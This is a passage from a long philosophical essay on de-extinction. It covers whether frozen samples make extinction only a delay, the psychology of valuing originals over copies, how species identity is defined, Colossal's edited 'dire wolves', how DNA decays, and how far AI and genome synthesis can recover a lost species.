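None of these writers concludes that the only loss from extinction is the time until a species is revived. Benford wanted to keep at least one species of every genus alive, partly because a revived animal would need a living relative to give birth to it. He also said that freezing samples shouldn't be seen as an alternative to protecting habitats. In an afterword, Brand calls de-extinction a small part of what genomic technology can do for conservation, and gives the inbred black-footed ferret as an example of a living species the technology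 could help. Oliver Ryder, a geneticist at San Diego's Frozen Zoo, told Inside Science that banking samples could provide "a richer legacy" for the future, because people are not going to save everything.

The work of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the far future, supports the argument only indirectly. In a 2013 chart of risks, he put the loss of one beetle species in the mildest category of severity, along with the destruction of an original Picasso. Longtermists, who think that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks, worry most about events that would permanently limit what civilisation can achieve. Losing a species would hardly do that if a later civilisation could rebuild it.

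The argument doesn't require welfarism. Someone who thinks the pupfish has final value could still accept the first premise if they value it for its colour, behaviour or genetic distinctness. Elliot and Bradford would reject that premise because they think history matters too. The second premise fails wherever nobody kept enough biological material to work from. CNN (2022) reported that the Frozen Ark, a British collection, had 48,000 samples from 5,500 species, but about 90% of them were DNA, which scientists can't use to clone an animal.

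Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because they concern what a mature civilisation could do. The delay is the only loss from extinction if such a civilisation will also exist and choose to rebuild what is missing. If the delay is supposed to be a small loss, that needs an argument too.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose a species would have survived for another million years but is missing for the first 500 years. It loses 0.05% of its future, which looks negligible to someone who takes a long enough view.

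A 500-year absence looks less negligible to the twenty or so generations who live without the species. By Solow's standard, every generation should have the option of being as well off as its predecessors, so it isn't enough for the later ones to be rich. Benford accepts that frozen samples provide none of the services of a living ecosystem and won't bring new foods or medicines any sooner. Other species may also depend on the missing one and be unable to survive 500 years without it.

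Some of what is lost during the delay can never be rebuilt. Devils Hole pupfish live for about a year, so 500 years is roughly 500 generations of evolution. Fish made from stored samples would begin where the old population stopped. No technology could recover the fish that would have evolved in the meantime, because they never existed. Benford hoped that biologists would compare his frozen insects with living ones a century or two later to see how they had evolved, which is possible only if the living ones survive.

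The argument about delay also works against the people most likely to use it. If a delay of 500 years hardly matters, Elliot's mining company could wait that long to extract the rutile. A mature civilisation might even be able to extract it without disturbing the dunes. If the company replies that people need titanium now, it may be right, but then it can't dismiss the interests of people who want the dunes now.

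### Whether anyone would rebuild

Drexler didn't assume that civilisation would reach maturity safely. He thought the dangers of molecular technology roughly balanced its promise, and saw reasons to consider it more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord roughly estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. That is his personal estimate, but even if the risk is much lower, some species might never get the second chance described in the argument.

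Frozen samples are also most likely to be lost when they are most needed. Benford points out that a power failure wouldn't destroy samples in liquid nitrogen, and that only a wholesale breakdown of industry plausibly would. But such a breakdown is also one of the most likely reasons for a mature civilisation to arrive late or never. The beetles in a forest might survive it, since they don't need people to maintain them.

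If a mature civilisation does arrive, it will probably rebuild some species, because doing so will be cheap. If reviving a beetle cost no more than a meal does today, one enthusiast among billions would be enough. But the beetle would need somewhere to live, and other people might object that it was dangerous or that its life would be unpleasant. Benford also expected future generations to edit the species they restored, for purposes that nobody can anticipate.

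Future generations might also not care. The passenger pigeon has admirers today because people saw the flocks and wrote about them, but most threatened beetles have had no such publicity. Hopkins lamented that "after-comers cannot guess the beauty been". Benford made a similar point about the books of Alexandria. If someone had saved them and hidden them in a cave, they would have done nobody any good until people were both able and willing to read them. *Resisting De-extinction* criticises picturing nature as an ancient book that scientists can read and boldly rewrite, and links this image to a stubbornly upbeat story about human creativity. The image makes it easy to assume that there will always be eager readers.

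Krieger's theory makes this problem worse. If people have to learn to want rare environments, those who grow up without them may never want them back. Someone who uses the theory to argue that nobody will miss a species therefore can't be confident that anyone will rebuild it. If there is an 80% chance of a mature civilisation, and a 50% chance that it would rebuild the species, then the species has only a 40% chance of returning.

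A welfarist could accept this. If people in the future have better things to do than make pupfish, they may be no worse off without them. But the argument was meant to show that the species would be missing only for a while. The conclusion that nobody need mind if it is missing forever depends on welfarism, not on future technology.

### Experiments with copies

Many people still feel that a perfect copy lacks something. Defenders of substitution sometimes attribute this feeling to a quirk of human psychology, and there is some evidence about how the quirk works.

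The psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom (2008) used a conjuring trick to convince children aged three to six that a machine could copy an object placed in one box and produce the duplicate in another. Children who had brought an ordinary toy were often happy to take the copy home. Most of those who had brought a toy or blanket they slept with wanted the original back, and some refused to let the experimenters copy it. In a second study, six-year-olds valued an object that had supposedly belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than its duplicate. They didn't value the original more when the experimenters had told them only that it was made of silver.

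Newman and Bloom (2012) ran five experiments in which adults read about an original object and a duplicate, then judged their value. The objects included paintings and ordinary artefacts such as furniture. Newman and Bloom found two main reasons why people value original art more than copies. People see an original as a unique creative performance, and they feel that some quality of the artist has passed to the object through physical contact, which psychologists call contagion.

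Neither study was about wild nature. Paul Rozin and colleagues (2004) came closer when they asked people about natural and artificial foods and medicines. The great majority of those who preferred the natural version still did after hearing that the artificial one was just as healthy or effective, and most still did after hearing that the two were chemically identical. They seem to have cared about where the food or medicine came from, as Elliot does about nature.

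### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a test for a bias towards things as they already are. They drew on evidence from psychology and economics, including a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with a reliable supply and others with frequent cuts. When researchers offered a choice of packages, 60% of the customers with a reliable supply wanted to keep what they had, and only 6% wanted the other group's service, even though it would have been 30% cheaper. Of the customers with frequent cuts, 58% preferred their own service, and only 6% would have paid 30% more for the reliable one. It is unlikely that both groups already had what suited them best.

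The reversal test applies to any quantity that people could raise or lower. If someone thinks that raising it would be bad, and that lowering it would be too, they need to explain why the present level happens to be the best one available. If they can't, they are probably biased.

Bostrom and Ord's main example was human intelligence, and they added a second test for people who can explain why they prefer the current level. In this test, a chemical in the water is about to make everyone less intelligent, and doctors prevent this with a permanent treatment that raises intelligence by the same amount. Years later, the chemical disappears, and everyone will become more intelligent than before unless doctors prevent it. Hardly anyone would want them to, which suggests that the original objection to raising intelligence was mostly a preference for the familiar.

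The first test looks awkward for conservationists. Most of them think it would be bad to have one species fewer, but few are eager for genetic engineers to make one more, so they seem committed to saying that the present number is exactly right. Conservationists have some good answers. They can say that a new species might become a pest, since Bostrom and Ord accept that risk can justify leaving things alone. Bostrom and Ord also accept explanations that appeal to those the change would affect, which is close to Nebel's claim that destruction can be bad for an existing thing while failing to create something isn't bad for anything. A conservationist could also deny having any view about the right number, just as someone can object to burning a Vermeer without claiming that the world has the ideal number of paintings.

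The second test counts against Cohen's account more than against Elliot's or Bradford's. Suppose a museum has displayed a copy of a Vermeer for a century, and then finds the original in its basement. Cohen's bias towards what exists gives no reason to favour the original, because both paintings exist. Yet almost everyone would want to hang the original, even though visitors had grown up with the copy. Similarly, if biologists found the last wild pupfish in a hidden pool long after tank fish had taken over Devils Hole, many people would want to return the wild fish to Devils Hole. People who prefer originals therefore sometimes want change, so their preference can't just be status quo bias.

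### What an explanation can show

It might still be a bias of some other kind, and contagion is the best candidate. Newman, Bloom and Gil Diesendruck found in 2011 that people were less keen to own a well-liked celebrity's sweater if someone had sterilised it. If they thought that sterilising it removed some trace of the celebrity's personality, they were mistaken, and a preference that depends on a mistake deserves little weight.

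But this doesn't discredit every preference for originals. Valuing a painting as somebody's performance requires no false beliefs, because somebody did perform it. Contagion also does little to explain why people prefer dunes that nobody has touched. Rozin's results fit Elliot's theory well, but they can't show whether people are right to care about natural origins. A defender of substitution would call the same results evidence of a widespread error.

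The children's blankets are weak evidence for either side. They show that attachment to a particular object begins early and doesn't come from knowing about the art market. But the blankets' irreplaceable value was personal to the children, and defenders of species need an impersonal kind, because nobody is attached to a species that hasn't been discovered.

The experiments give some reason to doubt Bradford's argument. She starts from the feeling that there would be something to be sad about if a demon replaced the Sistine Chapel with better art. If people would have that feeling whether or not anything irreplaceable had been lost, it is poor evidence that something has. But welfarists have to be careful with this argument, because evolution presumably explains why people think pain is bad, and few welfarists take that as a reason to doubt that pain is bad.

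A welfarist can reply that pain is different, because anyone who has been in pain knows directly that it is bad, and nobody experiences the fact that Michelangelo made a painting in that way. This is a good reason to be more confident that pain matters than that a painting's origin does, but it doesn't show that only pain and pleasure matter.

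## Whether a revived or copied species would be the same thing

People disagree about whether a revived species is a copy at all, whereas the children who brought their blankets to Hood and Bloom's copying machine had no doubt which blanket was the original. *US biotech firm announces birth of two more dire wolves* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Colossal Biosciences, a company in Dallas, announced the birth of two more dire wolves, bringing its total to five. Dire wolves died out 12,000 to 13,000 years ago, and many biologists think Colossal's animals are not dire wolves. Both sides largely agree about how the company made the animals but disagree about what it takes to belong to a species.

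### Individuals and kinds

One account treats a species as a kind, like gold. If all gold vanished and atoms of the same sort formed later, they would be gold too. Likewise, if the Devils Hole pupfish is a kind, any fish with the right genes or traits is a Devils Hole pupfish, no matter when it lives or who made it.

The philosopher David Hull used the gold example to explain a view he rejected. He and the biologist Michael Ghiselin held that each species is an individual, a particular thing that comes into existence, has a history and dies. On their account, a pupfish is part of its species roughly as a cell is part of a body, and it belongs to that species because of its ancestry. Ghiselin concluded that an extinct species, like a dead organism, cannot return. Hull thought that if wild turkeys happened to produce birds genetically identical to dodos, those birds would be a separate species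 because they had different ancestors.

This account fits evolution better. Members of a species vary, and biologists can rarely find genes that all of them have and nothing else does. A lineage, by contrast, can change a great deal and remain the same lineage. But in *A Pragmatic Approach to the Possibility of De-Extinction*, Slater and Clatterbuck deny that this account makes extinction permanent by definition. A watch that is taken apart and reassembled is the same watch, even if there was arguably no watch in between. Hull argued that a lineage can't have gaps because nothing reproduces at a distance. Slater and Clatterbuck reply that this is only how lineages normally continue, and that de-extinction, the revival of an extinct species, might be another way.

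Plants make their case more persuasive. Scientists have grown fertile *Silene stenophylla* plants from fruit tissue that lay in the Siberian permafrost for 30,000 years. If this tissue had been all that was left of the species, the new plants would surely still have been *Silene stenophylla*. Hull could say that the lineage never broke, because the tissue could still grow. But then a vial of frozen pupfish cells might continue the pupfish lineage too, and his account would allow much of what it seemed to rule out.

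Philip Kitcher, another philosopher, went further. Naturalists believed that one species of whiptail lizard had arisen when two older species interbred. Kitcher thought that if it died out and the same two species later produced indistinguishable lizards, calling them a new species would serve no biological purpose, even though they wouldn't descend from the extinct ones. He may be right about the biology, but anyone who valued the first lizards for their own history would have reason to distinguish the two populations.

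### Whether extinction can be reversed

The philosopher Julien Delord thinks there is something paradoxical about resurrecting a species, because nothing comes back from extinction on either of two views of what a species is. He raised the problem in *The nature of extinction* (2007) and returned to it in 2014. If a species is a kind, it merely lacked members for a while and never went extinct, so there is nothing to resurrect. If a species is a living process, the process ended with its last member, and the new animals are a modified branch of whatever living species scientists used to make them.

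Slater and Clatterbuck answer that a species is extinct when it has no living members, so extinction can be temporary. That deals with the first half of the paradox. The second half is harder to dismiss because it describes some methods of revival fairly well.

Delord also borrows an example from Gunn, who compared the extinction of a species to the death of an organism. On this analogy, a re-created species would not be the old species, just as a clone of Hitler would not be Hitler. But Slater and Clatterbuck point out that the clone would still be human. Reviving a species requires new members of that species, not the return of the old ones.

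In *The extinction and de-extinction of species*, Siipi and Finkelman (2017) distinguish four views of what revived animals would be and ask which definitions of species are compatible with each.

| View | Do the animals belong to the old species? | What happened to the species? | Definitions that may allow this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | No, they are copies | It is still extinct | Some based on interbreeding or ecological role |
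| Re-creation | Yes | It is still extinct | None of those considered |
| Non-extinction | Yes | It never went extinct | Those based on similarity or ancestry |
| Literal resurrection | Yes | It went extinct and came back | Those based on similarity |

Non-extinction sounds like a quibble, but it is a natural thing to say about the plant in the permafrost.

Siipi and Finkelman consider a strict interbreeding test, on which two animals belong to the same species only if they can actually breed with each other. Reviving an extinct species would then be impossible by definition, because no living animal can breed with one that died centuries ago. Slater and Clatterbuck think this test is too demanding, since two males of the same species would also fail it.

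Slater and Clatterbuck think that whether a revived animal is a *real* member of its species depends on why someone is asking. A revived passenger pigeon raised by another species might be a good guide to how big the extinct birds grew but a poor guide to how they flew. Scientists could count it as a passenger pigeon when studying size but not when studying flight. People still can't call an animal whatever they like, because it has to meet the definition they have chosen.

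### Clones and back-bred cattle

The Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat, has come closest to returning. The last one, a female named Celia, was found dead in January 2000, but scientists had already grown cells from samples of her skin. They fused these with goat eggs from which they had removed the nuclei, and one clone survived to birth, then died within minutes. The biologist Vincent Lynch, one of Colossal's harshest critics, accepts this as real de-extinction in *Colossal Disinformation*, because it carried forward Celia's own inheritance. (Strictly, the ibex was a subspecies.)

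The clone can probably count as an ibex under both accounts of species. It had Celia's nuclear genes, though some of the DNA outside the nucleus would have come from the goat egg. It also had the right ancestry, if frozen cells can carry on a lineage as frozen fruit can. But cloning probably couldn't have saved the ibex, since every clone of Celia would have been female and no males were left.

Some breeders are selecting cattle that resemble the aurochs, the extinct wild ancestor of domestic cattle. If the aurochs is a kind, defined by its traits, this back-breeding succeeds to the extent that it brings those traits back together in one animal. If the aurochs is an individual, defined by its lineage, the breeding may make no difference. Domestic cattle may have continued the aurochs lineage all along, in which case it never died out. Or they may have branched off as a separate species, in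 which case breeding them for long horns won't make them part of the aurochs lineage again.

If ancestry determines whether a revived animal belongs to the original species, editing the genes of a living relative is the hardest method to defend, because nearly all of the animal's DNA comes from the relative. If traits determine it, the case for this method depends on which traits the scientists reproduce.

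### Colossal's dire wolves

Colossal's scientists read DNA from dire wolf fossils and made 20 edits to 14 genes in grey wolf cells. They cloned the edited cells, and domestic dogs carried the embryos. According to Scientific American, the edits affected body size, fur, and the shape of the ears, skull and face. Fifteen of the edits copied variants that the company had identified in dire wolves.

The other five did not. The Wildlife Society's *Are dire wolves back and what would that mean* explains that one dire wolf gene linked to a pale coat can cause blindness and deafness in grey wolves, so the team produced white fur by a different genetic route known from domestic dogs. This resembles McGinn's case of the two unrelated birds that look alike, on a smaller scale, because the coat may look right but the animals didn't get it from dire wolves, even indirectly.

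In 2016, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) published guidelines for projects to revive extinct species. It called the term "de-extinction" misleading because no available method would produce a faithful replica of an extinct species. It preferred "proxy", meaning a substitute that resembles the extinct species in some way, and said the legitimate aim was to restore ecological functions lost with the original.

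In April 2025, the IUCN Canid Specialist Group's *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* declared that Colossal's first three animals were neither dire wolves nor proxies for them, because there was no evidence that they looked like dire wolves rather than grey wolves, and because knowledge of the dire wolf's appearance, behaviour and ecology is limited. The group also noted that dire wolves and grey wolves differ in thousands of genes, that the mammoths and giant ground sloths that dire wolves hunted are extinct, and that grey wolves now occupy the dire wolf's niche.

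The first reason is a little weaker now. The Straits Times reports that the two oldest animals weigh about 60 kilograms each, which is about a third more than an average grey wolf and in line with estimates from dire wolf fossils. Weight is limited evidence of resemblance, though, since many mastiffs weigh more. The second is a good reason to say nobody knows how close the resemblance is, but it doesn't show that the resemblance is poor.

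Colossal's argument for the name rests mainly on appearance. Its chief science officer, Beth Shapiro, uses a morphological definition of species, which classifies organisms by their form. This has a precedent in palaeontology, where researchers often have only bones to go on when they name an extinct species. She has also proposed a broader test, quoted by the writer Alex Trembath, under which an animal belongs to a species if it looks like that species, acts like it and fills its role.

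The wolves fail the last part of that test because they live on a secure preserve and Colossal doesn't plan to release them. In a document responding to the IUCN's guidelines, the company accepts that grey wolves and other living species now fill the dire wolf's ecological role. It calls its animals "proxy dire wolves" and concedes that significant differences from the originals are inevitable.

Shapiro told New Scientist in 2025 that the animals were "grey wolves with 20 edits", as Live Science's *'Our animals are gray wolves'* reported. She sees no contradiction, because she regards species definitions as human classification systems about which "everybody can disagree and everyone can be right" (quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Colossal reverses course AGAIN*, 2025). Ben Lamm, the chief executive, said in December 2026 that they are dire wolves, and that what other people call them is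 a question about words and taxonomy, not biology.

The company would lose something by calling the animals edited grey wolves, though, because the name affects what people conclude. Lynch reports that after the first announcement, the US Secretary of the Interior, Doug Burgum, wrote that de-extinction could help bring about "a future where populations are never at risk". Someone told only that the company had produced three large white grey wolves would be unlikely to conclude this.

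Lynch says that if 20 mutations could turn a grey wolf into a dire wolf, every human would be a separate species, since people differ from one another by about six million mutations. But Colossal chose its 20 mutations for their effects on the animal's appearance. Lynch's comparison suggests that the number of mutations is a poor guide to whether two animals belong to the same species, which also weakens his complaint that the company changed only a minute fraction of the genome.

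The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne uses the interbreeding test instead. In his blog post *Colossal Biosciences responds to criticism of the dire wolf de-extinction* (2025), he bets ten to one that the animals could produce fertile young with grey wolves, which would mean they are not a separate species.

Ancestry is an even clearer reason not to call the animals dire wolves. National Geographic reports that Colossal's own researchers traced the dire wolf lineage back about 4.5 million years, to interbreeding between two early canids. Apart from the 15 copied variants, the new animals are genetically no closer to dire wolves than other grey wolves are.

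Even if each animal were a dire wolf, the species would hardly be back. All five have male chromosomes. National Geographic's *What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals* (2026) reports that one of them, Khaleesi, developed outwardly female anatomy but has no working ovaries. The five come from only two grey wolf donors, and Colossal's chief animal officer says the gold standard for a breeding population would be 50. Rolston thinks a species is a lineage, and the pack can't continue a lineage of any kind until Colossal engineers fertile females, as it plans to do.

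### Whether being the same matters

Revived animals might be worth less than the originals even if biologists agreed that they belonged to the same species. Slater and Clatterbuck imagine polar bears that die out and return, but survive only because people keep altering their genomes or artificially inseminating them. These bears could pass every biological test for being polar bears and still lack the independence that people admired in the old ones.

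However, Slater and Clatterbuck don't always separate identity from value. They suggest that a perfect copy of the *Mona Lisa* would not be the *Mona Lisa*, partly because it would lack the original's historical value. It seems more natural to say that the copy lacks this value because Leonardo didn't paint it. If people's values help determine whether a revived species is the same species, then it would be circular to argue that it has the original's value because it is the same species.

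A revived population might also be a different species yet worth just as much. In *Why wake the dead?*, Lean rejects three arguments that revived animals ought to belong to the extinct species. The first is that de-extinction means re-creating a species, so making anything else doesn't count as de-extinction. Lean replies that de-extinction technologies are grouped together because they all use the remains of extinct populations as a resource, whatever people make from them.

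The second argument is that animals of a different species would be inauthentic and therefore worthless. Lean answers that people and cultures differ in how much they value authenticity, and that the novelty of the new animals will often be just as desirable. The first part is weak, because some people's indifference to authenticity doesn't make it unimportant. The second part is more convincing. Being new didn't count against the flora at Reposaari. An edited bird that spread the seeds of trees that had lost their old disperser might do as much good as the extinct bird had, and also have a value of its own.

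The third argument is that people owe amends to the species they wiped out, and can make them only by bringing back those same species. Odenbaugh's *Philosophy and ethics of de-extinction* also discusses whether justice might require people to revive species. Lean finds the argument unconvincing and thinks that acting on such a duty would leave the world with fewer species. This could happen, for example, if revival projects took money from the conservation of living species.

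Bradford could agree with Lean that the name matters little. On her theory, if every Devils Hole pupfish died, in the cavern and in the tank, fish cloned from frozen cells would keep much of the species' irreplaceable value because of their ancestry. A related pupfish genetically edited to look the same would keep far less of it, even if taxonomists gave it the old name.

In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a 2024 talk, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a related argument about minds. People can copy an AI system, rewind it and run it again, so in his view it never really commits to anything. He never wanted to frame a picture made by AI, because he could always get a thousand others as good. Humans may be different, because quantum mechanics rules out making a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. If a person's identity depends on physical details that fine,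 which Aaronson leaves open, nobody could back a person up. He suggested teaching AI systems to give special regard to beings that can't be copied, because "they only get one chance". A genome is more like an AI system, since people can store and copy its sequence. But a stored sequence isn't a living population, and it leaves out whatever the young learn from their parents. A species that nobody has sampled also has only one chance, though for practical reasons. Freezing some of its cells could change how much would be lost if the species died out, but it would be odd if its living members then deserved less regard.

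## How much of a lost species can be recovered

The argument for relying on a mature civilisation assumed that the information needed to rebuild a species would survive. Better technology may one day put that information to use if it survives, but won't help much if it doesn't, because many different animals would fit the remaining evidence and nobody could tell which of them had existed. The recoverable share (the fraction of a lost thing's value that a later reconstruction would bring back) therefore depends partly on what a species leaves behind. Most of the research on this is about DNA.

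### How DNA breaks down

A living cell constantly repairs its DNA. After death the repairs stop, and enzymes from the cell and from microbes cut the long molecules into pieces. *Deep-time paleogenomics and the limits of DNA survival* (Dalén, Heintzman and colleagues, 2023) describes the slower damage done by water. Water removes some of the genetic letters, which weakens the strand until it breaks. It also alters the letter C so that sequencing machines read it as T. The false Ts follow a pattern, so researchers can correct many of them, but they can't undo the breaks. In very old samples the pieces are often less than 35 letters long.

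If every link in a strand is equally likely to break, the share of stretches that are still whole after t years is e^(−kLt), where L is the length of the stretch and k is the yearly chance that any one link breaks. Long stretches therefore disappear much sooner than short ones. *Patterns of aDNA damage through time and environments* compares values of k for several kinds of remains, and these give the following half-lives:

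| Remains | k per year | Half-life of a 100-letter stretch | Half-life of a 30-letter stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects and their relatives, dried on pins | 0.00046 | 15 years | 50 years |
| Pressed plants | 0.00021 | 33 years | 110 years |
| Bones of moa, extinct flightless birds | 0.000027 | 260 years | 850 years |

Quanta Magazine's *Why ‘De-Extinction’ Is Impossible (But Could Work Anyway)* (2022) gives DNA a half-life of about 521 years. That estimate is for 242-letter stretches of mitochondrial DNA in moa bones from places that average about 13°C, though people often quote it as if it applied everywhere. DNA from a cell's nucleus breaks down faster than mitochondrial DNA, but DNA can last far longer in permafrost. *Assessing the feasibility of machine learning for ancient DNA age prediction* puts the record for DNA from an individual organism at about 1.3 million years.

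Heat speeds the decay of DNA. *Ancient DNA preservation in the Caribbean* (Ramos-Madrigal, Iraeta-Orbegozo and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from more than 300 samples of human bone and teeth, that DNA there decays about four times as fast as in temperate regions and 14 times as fast as in subpolar ones. The researchers expect to have trouble recovering any from remains much more than 5,000 years old. This is unfortunate for conservation, because most species live in the tropics.

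DNA can still be useful after its half-life. A specimen contains DNA from a huge number of cells, and the copies break in different places, so overlapping pieces may cover most of a genome. The difficulty is working out where each piece belongs.

### The Christmas Island rat

Researchers usually place each DNA fragment by finding where it matches the genome of a close living relative. A fragment from a region where the two species differ greatly may match nothing.

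*Probing the genomic limits of de-extinction in the Christmas Island rat* (Lin, Duchêne and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this method misses. The rat died out between 1898 and 1908. Thomas Gilbert, who led the team, told Quanta that it was "like the best-case scenario", since the samples were fairly fresh and the Norway brown rat, a close relative, has an extremely well-studied genome. The DNA came from two dry skins that were collected between 1900 and 1902 and ended up in a museum in Oxford (Asimov Press, *Extinct Christmas Island Rat Genome Sequenced; Plans for De-Extinction*).

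The team read each position in the genome more than 60 times on average, but nearly 5% of it was still missing. They recovered less than 90% of the sequence of each of 1,661 genes, and 26 genes were missing entirely. Genes for the immune system and the sense of smell were especially likely to be incomplete. These genes tend to evolve quickly, so an island rat might be expected to differ most from its relatives in them.

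Four years later, in *Mapping the Genomic Limits of De-Extinction in the Face of Ancient DNA Degradation*, Lin, Long and colleagues (2026) asked whether more sequencing would fill the gaps. Using the black rat as the guide instead of the brown rat cut the missing share to 3.44%. They then broke up a brown rat's genome on a computer and tried to reassemble it with the black rat as the guide. Even when they read each position 110 times, about 4% of the guide remained uncovered. When they used the brown rat's own genome as the guide, less than 1% remained uncovered. Most of the gap therefore came from differences between the species, which extra sequencing can't remove.

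These percentages measure how much of the living relative's genome the fragments cover, which makes them misleading in two ways. Some uncovered stretches may be ones the Christmas Island rat lost as it evolved, in which case nothing is missing. And a stretch that only the Christmas Island rat had would have no counterpart in the relative's genome, so it wouldn't count as missing even if nobody could place it. Because the method works worst on whatever the relative doesn't share, a genome that is 95% complete may contain much less than 95% of what made the species unusual. This matters more to people who value species for being distinct.

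Some information that cannot be recovered today may still be preserved in specimens. Ben Novak, who works on reviving the passenger pigeon, told Quanta that even with an extinct species' full genetic code, an edited animal would have its living relative's gene order and number of chromosomes. But *Three-dimensional genome architecture persists* (2024) describes a 52,000-year-old piece of mammoth skin in which the DNA was still folded much as it had been in life. By finding which parts of the DNA lay close together, the researchers assembled 28 pieces as long as whole chromosomes.

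Dalén and colleagues note that the standard way of preparing ancient DNA for sequencing typically captures only 10–50% of the molecules that researchers have extracted. Better methods may therefore recover a lot more, if tissue remains to be sampled. Because sampling destroys tissue, a museum that expects technology to improve has a good reason to leave part of each rare specimen unsampled.

### What AI adds

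In October 2026, Colossal, the company behind the edited wolves, announced that it was using AI to help bring back the dodo. It plans to edit the genome of the Nicobar pigeon, the dodo's closest living relative. The two birds' genomes differ in hundreds of thousands of places that might matter. Scientists would normally find the important differences by comparing many members of the species, but they have only one complete dodo genome, and Colossal describes even that one as 95% filled.

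According to KSL's *US company announces progress toward resurrecting the extinct dodo*, Colossal's system, GenoMorph, learned how skulls and beaks develop in more than 70 living bird species. It then picked out about 2,300 places in the dodo's genome that might explain the shape of its beak. Colossal is now testing these in the laboratory.

By Colossal's description, GenoMorph mainly sorts through genetic differences that scientists can already see, although *AI Is Helping Bring Back the Dodo* (Kluger, 2026) describes it as filling in "the genetic blanks". Its suggestions are hypotheses about what those differences do, which researchers can test by editing bird cells. But if a stretch of dodo DNA has not survived in any specimen, no experiment on a pigeon can reveal which letters it contained.

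A model could still make a good guess at the missing DNA. In 2025, the Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, a model trained to predict DNA sequences using more than nine trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. Given the sequence on one side of a gap, a model like this can propose a continuation that looks like real bird DNA.

Suppose the dodo genome has 1,000 gaps of one letter each, and at each gap nine out of ten related birds have an A and the rest have a G. The best guess is A every time. If the dodo followed the same odds, about 100 guesses would be wrong, all at places where the dodo differed from most of its relatives. A better model could make fewer mistakes by using the surrounding letters, but only where those letters are evidence of what is missing. Where they aren't, the reconstruction will be more like other birds than the dodo really was.

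The genome recovered for the Christmas Island rat is missing 4.65% of the brown rat's genome, or about 120 million letters. Elsewhere, the two species differ at about 2.4% of positions. If the gaps differed at the same rate, filling them with brown rat DNA would put in nearly 3 million wrong letters. The real number would probably be higher, because the gaps tend to fall where the species differ most. Many of these errors might not affect the animal, but nobody would know which ones.

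How much a guessed gene sequence matters depends on why people value the species. If they value the dodo for its looks and its place in the forest, a plausible gene that works may be good enough. On Bradford's theory, a guessed sequence is worth less even if it happens to be right, because it comes from living pigeons, not dodos. Guessing is also a problem for people who think a good enough copy leaves nothing to regret, because they can't tell how good the copy is without a record of the original.

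### Writing a genome

Someone who knew every letter of a dodo's genome would still have to build it. A bird's genome has a little over a billion letters. By the end of 2025, researchers had designed or built much shorter ones:

| Genome | Length in letters | What researchers had done | How many times longer a bird's genome is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virus that infects bacteria | 5,400 | Designed about 300 versions with AI, of which 16 worked | About 200,000 |
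| A very simple bacterium | 580,000 | Generated similar sequences with Evo 2, but only on a computer | About 1,900 |
| *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium | 4 million | Built a heavily rewritten genome that kept the cell alive | About 280 |
| Baker's yeast | 12 million | Built versions of all 16 chromosomes, but not yet all in one cell | About 90 |

People designed the synthetic *E. coli* and yeast genomes by altering natural ones, so AI had designed working genomes only at the scale of a virus. A gene for a beak also has to work throughout the growth of an embryo, which is much harder to test than whether a virus can infect a bacterium. A mature civilisation could presumably write a genome of a billion letters, but even much better engineering may never recover a missing stretch of dodo DNA.

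Colossal Biosciences avoids building a whole dodo genome by editing a pigeon's, but it also has to get the edits from cells in a dish into a bird. In 2025 it announced that, after testing more than 300 mixtures of nutrients and other substances, it had found one that kept pigeon germ cells, the precursors of eggs and sperm, growing in the laboratory. When its scientists injected the cells into the embryos of surrogate birds, the cells moved to the ovaries or testes, where they could in time produce eggs or sperm. The company has also hatched chickens from an artificial egg. Scientific American's *A contentious effort to ‘resurrect’ the extinct moa and dodo* calls this an interesting technical feat, but quotes the researcher Victoria Herridge's view that "nothing will ever bring back a dodo". Kluger expects the bird in the early 2030s, but KSL reports that Colossal gave no date for hatching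 one.

Kluger (2026), in *The Woolly Mammoth's Comeback Is Taking Longer Than Expected*, reports that Colossal has moved its target for the birth of a mammoth from 2028 to the early 2030s. The company first thought it would have to edit about 60 elephant genes. As it learned more about what the genes did, the figure rose to about 150, and it is still rising, partly because a mammoth needed tiny ears to keep warm and oil glands to maintain its coat. This is a reason to be cautious about early estimates of how few edits a species needs.

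A partial mammoth may still be useful. George Church, who helped start the project, told Quanta that he knew of nobody who demanded a perfect copy. His practical aim was to help Asian elephants live in the Arctic. Gilbert described the likely result as a "hairy elephant".

### What the genome leaves out

Nearly all the cells in an animal have the same genome but differ in which genes are active. Much of this control is written in the DNA itself, so an intact genome preserves it. But an embryo also starts with proteins and RNA (working copies of genes) from the egg, and with chemical marks on its DNA that affect which genes switch on. A revived mammoth would have to develop from an elephant's egg.

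Remains occasionally show which genes were active, as the 52,000-year-old mammoth skin partly did. Science News' *40,000-year-old woolly mammoth RNA offers a peek into its last moments* describes RNA from the leg of a young mammoth called Yuka, which suggests that his muscles were exhausted when he died. Channel 8's *Scientists Sequence Ancient RNA From Woolly Mammoth* reports that only three of ten frozen samples contained any RNA, and that only Yuka's had enough to reconstruct which genes were active. Even Yuka's muscle can't show which were active months before birth, when a mammoth's trunk was forming. This gap may not matter much where a close relative can supply the egg, but that is hard to know for an animal nobody has seen alive.

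Animals also depend on microbes. Young koalas eat special droppings from their mothers, which give them bacteria that help them digest eucalyptus leaves. Frozen koala skin cells wouldn't preserve those bacteria if koalas died out. Gilbert suspects that gaps in a genome could cause a similar problem, because he thinks genes shape which microbes an animal carries. He told the Center for Evolutionary Hologenomics (2022) that he hoped to test this.

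Species that depend on a host can die out with it, or even when people save the host. In the 1980s, vets took the last wild California condors into captivity and treated them for parasites. The condors recovered, but a louse that lived only on them seems to have died out. Few people miss the louse, but anyone who thinks every species has final value has to count its extinction as a loss.

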